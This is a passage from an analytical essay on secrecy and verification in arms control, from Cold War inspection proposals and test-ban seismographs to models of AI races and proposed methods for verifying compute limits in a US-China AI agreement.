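Trust between governments mattered too, and weaker countries did not always choose secrecy. In the 1980s and 1990s, when relations with the United States were fairly good, China let American visitors into almost all the places where it developed nuclear weapons. It did so even though it was far weaker than the United States and knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers. The visits stopped after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied.

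### The American reply

American critics say that if China's nuclear forces are as unthreatening as it claims, it should be willing to show more. Wu answers that secrecy is poor evidence of a hidden arsenal, since outsiders can estimate how much nuclear material China has produced and therefore how many weapons it could have built. Coe and Vaynman's model partly supports him, because in the model a state may refuse inspectors simply to avoid becoming easier to attack.

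A stronger American reply comes from Cheng's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2025), which was written at an American nuclear weapons laboratory but is not a statement of official policy. Cheng argues that China's lack of transparency makes it unclear how far its arsenal will grow, and that this uncertainty has led to worst-case assumptions. China points to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But a government can change its intentions much faster than its forces, so a rival will usually want to know about the forces as well.

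Both arguments can be right. Secrecy may protect a small force from attack in the short term but also give a rival a reason to build more weapons over the next decade. Soviet secrecy had both effects during the missile gap.

The Chinese argument also weakens as China's arsenal grows. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, which summarises an essay by the nuclear expert Tong Zhao, gives a projection of more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030. If weakness were the main reason for secrecy, China should gradually reveal more.

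There is little sign of this so far. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper, still says that transparency should be voluntary and that openness about intentions and policies matters most. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the white paper offers only a limited explanation of China's build-up. But China's force is still much smaller than the American one, so this isn't yet a decisive test.

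China has been more open about chemicals. According to the white paper, it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member. Wu recalls that China wanted tighter limits on inspectors than the United States did during the treaty negotiations, and that the two countries later switched positions. A visit to a chemical plant doesn't help anyone find Chinese missiles, so the argument about weakness gives China little reason to object.

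### Have Chinese writers applied this to AI?

The white paper's section on military AI calls for human control, international rules and trust between countries. It does not argue that transparency favours the strong. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University goes further in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, recommending that the United States and China manage their competition through "transparency and predictability".

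Chinese experts discuss being behind in AI. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, an earlier study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up military AI. An article on the website China-US Focus says that neither country is willing to look weak in AI. Both points could support an argument for secrecy, but the study and the article use them to explain why the two countries are racing. Other Chinese writers may have linked them to secrecy.

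The nuclear argument fits some parts of AI better than others. A missile is easier to destroy once a rival knows where it is, but publishing a model's weights puts copies on computers all over the world, where nobody could destroy them all. This may help explain why Chinese companies that trail the best American ones can publish so much. Data centres and advanced chips are more like missiles, since China has fewer of them and a full list would expose them.

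### Racing to the Precipice

An exchange of information that favours one country might still make both safer, or put both in more danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to examine how knowledge of a rival affects the risk of an AI disaster.

In the simplest version, two teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

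A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 1, the team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose μ is 2 and e is 1. The result depends on what the teams know:

- **No information.** Neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one cut its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to about 55 percent, but its chance of winning without a disaster would fall to about 49 percent. Both therefore choose full safety.
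- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability. Its best choice is a safety level of half that number, so a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75. Weak teams take the fewest precautions because they would otherwise have almost no chance of winning.
- **Public information.** Both teams know both capabilities. The leader can afford a safety level only as large as its lead, because the other team would give up all its precautions to overtake it. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of about 0.2.

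The table gives the chance of disaster for three pairs of teams, and the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 25% | 80% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 80% | 90% |
| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

Learning about a rival makes the leader much safer if the rival is far behind and much more dangerous if the rival is close. This knowledge increases the danger on average because close races are common. With private information, the worst risks arise when both teams are weak. Both have a capability below 0.5 only about 6 percent of the time, but they are within 0.5 of each other about 44 percent of the time.

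Armstrong and colleagues state in their summary that more information increases the danger, but their results include exceptions. If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 56 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information. Disclosure makes both teams safer on average in this case because they are less hostile and because skimping on safety matters more, relative to skill, in deciding the winner.

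### When disclosure helps and when it harms

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, a state's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20.

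When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by taking fewer precautions, even if it knows its rival is close. Public information then does more good than harm, because it also reveals when the states are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. When decisiveness is high, a small advantage almost guarantees victory, so two states that know they are close will give up most of their precautions. In one set of examples, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that.

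Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as scientists grow more certain of what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and they raced to build it in secret.

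It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. The paper, published in 2023, cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. It also warned that exaggerated claims of rapid progress could make states less careful. AI has since improved much faster than many experts expected, which may mean developers now have a clearer idea of what works. But a company can release the best AI system and lose its lead within months, which suggests a small advantage does not decide the race. We therefore cannot firmly conclude from the two models whether the United States and China should tell each other how capable their best systems are.

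The historical evidence is also thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one case for each combination of public or private information with a large or small gap:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, low risk | Race to build intercontinental missiles, high risk |
| Public information | Space race, high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, low risk |

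The missile race is a good example of a state racing because it wrongly thought it was behind, and they argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this. The other cases fit less well. The space race was expensive but, as they acknowledge, probably less dangerous than many other technology races. Countries also had reasons to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had little to do with knowing how far behind they were, such as access to civilian nuclear technology.

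### What the models leave out

Both models assume that the two sides know the same amount about each other, so they cannot show what happens when one society is more open. They also leave out the possibility of attack. In the models, a state that reveals it is far behind loses the race, but a Soviet Union that admitted its weakness during the missile gap would also have been easier to attack. The Chinese strategists worry about this danger, and a complete model would have to include it along with the risk of losing the race.

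The models also treat capability as fixed, so a state that learns it is behind cannot work harder to catch up. Real governments may try to catch up, since Chinese experts have used the American lead to argue for more military AI. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work in which a larger gap reduced the risk between states with little enmity but increased it between bitter rivals.

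Another assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster, though a trailing AI company can also have a serious accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level affect the risk of disaster too, that risk rises, partly because each state benefits less from its own precautions.

The number of competitors may matter more than what they know. In the example with μ at 2 and e at 1, the chance of disaster with five teams under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is 60 percent with no information and about 67 percent with either private or public information. Both the United States and China have several leading AI companies, so treating each country as a single team may understate the risk.

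Newer work focuses more on why rivals race than on what they know. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the size of a possible disaster has no effect on the decision to race, because the disaster would hurt everyone equally. As a simplified example, suppose the risk from either country's AI lowers both countries' payoffs by 10, and being first adds 5. A country that expects its rival to go ahead gets −5 if it goes first and −10 if it does not. If the risk lowers payoffs by 1,000 instead, going first is still better by 5.

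In this example, telling a country how dangerous the technology is would not stop the race, but evidence that its rival was prepared to wait might, since both would get 0 if neither went ahead.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the idea that each country does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. It argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race too, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than governments think. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind leads to less safe development, which agrees with the older models' prediction that weaker competitors take more risks. However, behaviour in a simplified experiment is weak evidence of what a government would do.

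Racing can also change how much each side knows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to increase secrecy and so make public debate about the dangers harder. If so, countries may stop sharing information when they most need to show they are being careful.

In the two older models, the dangerous information is about capability. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping it secret can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement to slow down. Countries could avoid part of this problem by instead sharing accident reports and test methods, which usually reveal little about who is ahead.

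## Can an agreement even out what the two sides reveal?

Rivals seldom know the same amount about each other before an agreement, and the agreement could try to correct the difference. Negotiators would first have to decide whether to equalise each side's duties, the new information each side reveals, or how much each side ends up knowing about the other.

### Three standards that conflict

In the example of the 100 facts, the closed state starts out knowing 70 facts about its open rival, and the open state knows 20 about the closed one. Suppose each may inspect half of the other's sites, chosen at random. Each then sees 50 facts, some of which it already knew. Both states accept the same inspections, but the open state learns 40 new facts and the closed state only 15.

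| What the agreement makes equal | New facts for the open state | New facts for the closed state | Final knowledge, open state | Final knowledge, closed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | 40 | 15 | 60 | 85 |
| Added disclosure | 15 | 15 | 35 | 85 |
| Final knowledge | 50 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

If both sides disclose the same number of additional facts, the closed state keeps its 50-fact lead. Requiring equal final knowledge removes that lead, but in this case the closed state must reveal 50 facts and receive none. An agreement can meet both standards only if the two sides knew equal amounts to begin with.

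In 1956, General Twining advised Eisenhower to bring American knowledge of Soviet air power "up to a level corresponding to their knowledge of ours". For both sides to end up with equal knowledge, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal more than the United States did, and it had no obvious reason to agree.

His condition would also have been very hard to check. To confirm that they knew equally much about each other, the two governments would have had to share how much they already knew, including what their spies had found. Visits and flights are much easier to count, which is probably why treaties usually give both sides equal duties without trying to equalize how much each side learns.

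American officials tried to catch up through other exchanges. According to CIA's *East West Exchange Visits*, the government asked for a return visit when Soviet specialists came to the United States. It also negotiated a broad exchange agreement, partly to make up for what the article calls the "vast store of knowledge" that Soviet officials could get from American publications.

### Matching zones by area or contents

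In 1957 the two governments discussed zones meant to answer the complaint that equal rights would expose more of one country than the other. The Soviet Union proposed zones of equal area, but this did not resolve the complaint.

A year earlier, the United States had instead suggested a trial in test areas with matching contents. According to Boulden, each area would cover 20,000 to 30,000 square miles and contain a naval installation, an air force unit and an army combat unit, but nothing sensitive. This would have been fairly even, because neither side would have shown much that it wanted to hide. The trial would have tested the inspection methods, but with so little revealed, it would have done little to reassure anyone.

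Matching larger zones by contents was harder, and even officials of the same government could not agree on what a zone was worth. American records in an online archive run by ICAAD, an advocacy group, show that Secretary of State Dulles sided with the Joint Chiefs of Staff against Harold Stassen's new zones. Dulles thought the zones heavily favoured the Soviet Union in military and industrial importance. He also expected members of Congress from the West Coast to object if Soviet inspectors could visit only their region. Stassen denied that the zones were unequal. In the same records, he also explained why the European zone the West had offered in August 1957 must have looked unfair to Moscow.

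Matching the contents of two zones was also circular, because each government needed to know what was in the other's zone, and the inspectors were supposed to find that out.

The idea continued after the 1957 talks. *From the Open Skies proposal of 1955 to the Norstad Plan 1960* (Tal, 2008) traces a later proposal by the American general Lauris Norstad for limited inspection in Central Europe and the Arctic. The proposal failed, and the Soviet Union did not open a large zone to foreign inspectors until the Stockholm agreement of 1986.

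### Simultaneous exchange and escorts

Some remedies dealt with the risk of being cheated during an exchange. Under the detailed American plan of August 1955, the two countries would have exchanged their military blueprints in stages, each giving similar kinds of information at the same time. Inspectors could have made spot checks immediately. If one government lied about its airfields, the other would have given away only its own list of airfields and could have withheld the rest.

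This was a sensible precaution, but it did not make the exchange more equal. Even if both sides handed over their lists of airfields at the same time, the Soviet Union would have learned little that it could not read elsewhere.

The plan also put a representative of the host country on every flight, which partly answered the charge of espionage. This escort could confirm that the pilot followed the agreed rules and did not use forbidden equipment. But the escort could not stop a permitted camera from photographing whatever lay below, and the Soviet government objected mainly to the photographs.

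The Soviet Union rejected the plan, so nobody tried either measure in the 1950s. Both later became normal. The INF Treaty began with an exchange of data about missiles and their locations, and hosts escorted the inspectors who came to check the data. Members of the host country's armed forces also travelled on observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty.

### Opening a country one zone at a time

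By the early 1960s each side had reduced its position to a slogan. *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) gives the Soviet one as "no more control than there is disarmament" and the Western one as "no more disarmament than there is control". The Soviet government was willing to let inspectors watch it destroy weapons but, according to a critic in a United Nations debate, regarded any attempt to learn about the weapons it kept as espionage. Inspectors who only watch a country destroy 100 missiles can't tell whether it has 50 left or 5,000.

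Harvard law professor Louis Sohn thought disarming by territory might satisfy both sides. In a March 1961 talk, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control*, he suggested that each country distribute its arms among ten areas. Its rival would choose one, and the country would disarm that area completely under full inspection. The other nine would stay closed for the time being.

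The plan works like the rule for sharing a cake in which one child cuts and the other chooses. If a country put half of its missiles in one area, its rival would pick that area and the country would lose half of its missiles at once, so it has a reason to spread them evenly. After the first step, it would have given up about a tenth of its weapons and opened a tenth of its territory. Inspection would therefore keep pace with disarmament, as the Soviet Union had asked.

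The United States put a version of this into the draft disarmament treaty it presented in April 1962. The American ambassador to the United Nations, Stevenson (1962), in *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*, sent the other members the full text that November. In the first stage, lasting three years, the major powers would cut each main type of weapon by 30 percent and destroy the surplus at supervised depots. Inspectors would check the remaining weapons in this way:

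1. Each government would divide its country into zones and declare the total forces in each, without saying exactly where they were.
2. Other countries would choose a zone to inspect.
3. The government would then reveal the exact locations in that zone, and inspectors would search it from the air and on the ground.
4. The zone would stay open while inspectors moved on to others, until the whole country was open at the end of the third stage.

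Inspectors would probably have missed a cheat early on. If a government had hidden missiles in one zone out of ten, and inspectors opened three at random in the first stage, they would have had a 30 percent chance of opening that one. But the honest side would still have had 70 percent of its weapons at that point, so it could have tolerated some uncertainty.

Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, raised the plan with Khrushchev on 25 July 1962. According to the State Department's record, Thompson said it was a serious effort to accommodate the Soviet preoccupation with secrecy. Khrushchev replied that the Americans could easily arrange to inspect all his rocket bases, because he had only a limited number and the Americans knew where they were. Thompson answered that a 30 percent cut would open only 30 percent of the zones.

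Khrushchev had the stronger argument. If all his rocket bases had been in three zones out of ten, and the Americans had chosen those three, they would have seen every base by the time he had given up 30 percent of his missiles. Choosing zones at random would have made this less likely, but the American draft required only that someone other than the host choose them.

Khrushchev also complained that nobody could check a 30 percent cut without knowing the total he had started with. Thompson correctly said that this would not require inspecting all the missiles, but the draft did require each government to declare how many it had. A few days later, Thompson wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared more about hiding his "relative weakness". Opening the country by zones would have kept the missiles' locations secret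 for a while, but would not have hidden how many there were.

The negotiations on general disarmament failed, so no country ever opened itself up in this way.

### Seismographs instead of inspectors

In the test ban talks, negotiators tried to replace inspectors with instruments. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake, and a seismograph can record it from far away. The West had proposed a worldwide network of 180 control posts with international crews. TIME reported that 19 would be in the Soviet Union and 16 in the United States, with teams of inspectors ready to investigate suspicious tremors. The Soviet government called this another form of espionage.

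In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial East-West scientific meetings, suggested a large system of automatic recording stations as an alternative, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The instruments would be sealed in containers so that the host could not alter the records without leaving a trace. A seismograph would record only tremors, whereas a foreign technician living at a control post might notice a great deal about the surrounding country.

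Khrushchev accepted the idea on a small scale. He offered to host two or three stations, and in January 1963 he agreed to move two of them to places that Kennedy preferred. The two sides still disagreed about who would look after the stations. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American reports telling the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov that international staff would have to be present at every station in the Soviet Union. Kuznetsov replied that each country's own detection system was enough. The Americans had a good reason for their demand, since a seal is useful only if someone trustworthy can examine it, but it would have brought back the foreigners whom the sealed stations were supposed to replace.

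Seismographs could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States also wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three visits a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the American view that underground tests smaller than five kilotons could escape detection from outside. But it argued that four extra visits could not make a real difference to either country. If there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would find it 3 percent of the time with three visits and 7 percent with seven. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would improve their chances under either limit.

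The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where the sealed stations would have been needed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 revived the idea. Its global network of seismic and other stations has operated for many years and shares its data with member states, even though the treaty has not come into force.

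### Proving the size of a training run

Some proposals for AI have a similar purpose to the sealed seismograph. They would let a country prove one narrow claim, such as that it had not trained a model with more than an agreed amount of compute, without handing over the model or explaining how it was made. AI chips do not give off a signal as convenient as a tremor. The closest equivalent is their electricity use, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from this alone what the chips were doing if a government was trying to disguise it.

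They suggest a kind of bookkeeping instead. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. A forbidden training run would need 2 million. The owner declares permitted jobs that took 6.5 million chip-hours and says the chips were idle for the other 0.7 million. If the declaration is true, there was no room for the forbidden run. To hide one, the owner would have had to lie about at least 1.3 million chip-hours of the declared work, or a fifth of it.

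Inspectors can look for such a lie without seeing all the work, by repeating small samples of it in a data centre that both sides trust. If they repeat 20 samples chosen at random, and repetition always exposes a false record, they have about a 99 percent chance of catching the owner.

This resembles the inspection of zones, but sampling protects an AI company less well than it would have protected the Soviet Union. Inspecting a zone full of airfields would have revealed little about the missiles in the next zone, but a single sample of a training run may contain a complete copy of the model at that moment, so one leak could give the model away. The trusted data centre would therefore have to be very secure and show inspectors only whether the results matched, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

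Inspectors can make simpler checks that disclose less:

- **Whether a chip is busy.** Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposal to send coded challenges to chips at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation.
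- **Where a chip is.** A chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. This would be much less useful to a saboteur than an address. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.
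- **Whether chips can train together.** Large training runs require chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions mostly requires sending text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with one another but restrict the connection to the outside. They would need to visit the site and watch the equipment, but not to read any code.

Scher and Thiergart think the last method is especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology. It would work for checking a promise to use certain chips only for running finished models, but it would not help a company prove that a large training run had stayed just below a limit.

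The owner of a finished model does not want to release its weights for testing, and the tester may not want to reveal the questions. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that neither side can look into, and both sides could approve the program beforehand. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined attack by a major government.

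Even a perfectly private proof would reveal something. A company that proves it used less than a certain amount of compute shows its rival the most it could have used. It can reveal less by proving only that it stayed under the legal limit, without publishing the exact figure.

The reassurance may also weaken over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that amount, but expect better algorithms to produce more capable models from the same compute. An inspector could then confirm that a run was legal without showing that the model was safe.

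### What the six layers would reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, which it calls layers. Three use hardware and three depend on people. They cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A government could combine them so that one layer catches what another misses. The last column of the table is an inference from how each layer works.

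| Layer | What it could show | What else it might reveal | Readiness in July 2025 | Works better in an open society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs, models and data a chip used | Nearly everything the chip did, if someone broke the security | Some features common, but not yet secure enough | No |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether that data fits the declared work | Code or parts of a model, if the device leaked | Needs research and new equipment | No |
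| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated samples | Whether declared work was real and accounts for the chips' time | How busy a site is, and the samples if they leaked | Unsolved problems, such as faked samples | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee reports | Other secrets the employee knows | Could begin fairly quickly | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and admissions | Details of unrelated work | Could begin fairly quickly | Yes |
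| National intelligence | Any violation that a spy agency discovers | Anything else it discovers | Already in use | Yes, but the agency's skill matters too |

The hardware layers could make disclosure much more even, because a power meter works the same way in California and in Guizhou. But governments could not yet rely on these layers in 2025. The study found plausible solutions to all the technical problems it identified, but predicted that a determined government would get round the hardware until engineers had built and tested much more of it. It was a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, so even this cautious optimism may be too strong.

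Hardware also creates an inequality unrelated to press freedom. American companies design most of the world's best AI chips, so China would have to trust its rival's products to keep its secrets. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security flaws in a chip it sold in China, though Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. American inspectors would have similar doubts about Huawei's chips. External devices that both sides have examined might avoid some of this suspicion, and inspectors could add them to chips already in use.

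### When checking depends on people

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, which makes them attractive while the hardware is unfinished. But the same programme could work much better in one country than in another. Suppose that a secret violation involves 50 people. If each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If fear of punishment in a second country reduces each person's chance to 0.2 percent, the chance of a report there falls to about 10 percent. A violation in that country would have to involve roughly 500 people to be as likely to be reported as one involving 50 people in the first.

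These numbers are invented, but the direction is probably right for the United States and China. An American employee can speak to a newspaper, hire a lawyer or complain to Congress. A Chinese employee who told foreigners about a secret AI project would risk prosecution under broad espionage and state-secrets laws, and would have no independent court or press to turn to.

The difference is only partial, since American companies have also tried to silence employees, and an American who gave a foreign government details of a classified project could go to prison. An agreement could require both governments to protect people who confidentially report violations to an inspectorate both sides accept, but Americans might doubt that Beijing would keep the promise.

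Interviews have the same weakness, since an employee may be afraid to answer honestly with officials nearby. In 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to take Iraqis and their families out of Iraq for interviews, but the inspectors almost never used it. Better lie detectors might help one day, though governments could also use them to persecute people.

Public records would be an additional check rather than a separate layer. They would help Chinese inspectors more than American ones, because American data centres generate more of them.

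This inequality matters most for undeclared activities. A meter can show what happens in a known data centre but not that there are no others. Scher and colleagues propose tracking the production of new chips and banning groups of more than 16 advanced chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Finding chips that had already disappeared would still require spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

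Scher and colleagues would also ban some research on better algorithms, which a small team might do without much compute. They rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this ban. They acknowledge that their agreement could leak sensitive information and would give up the American lead in AI. A secret research team would probably be easier to discover in the United States than in China, so the same ban could restrain Americans more.

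The United States could ask for more inspections in China to make up for the witnesses and records it lacks there. Twining wanted a similar arrangement in 1956, with unequal duties that would give the two sides more equal knowledge. China could object that it had to reveal more of its secrets because American society was more open. Both governments could more easily accept identical meters and location checks, once engineers had made them reliable, because neither would have to let its citizens speak freely to foreigners.
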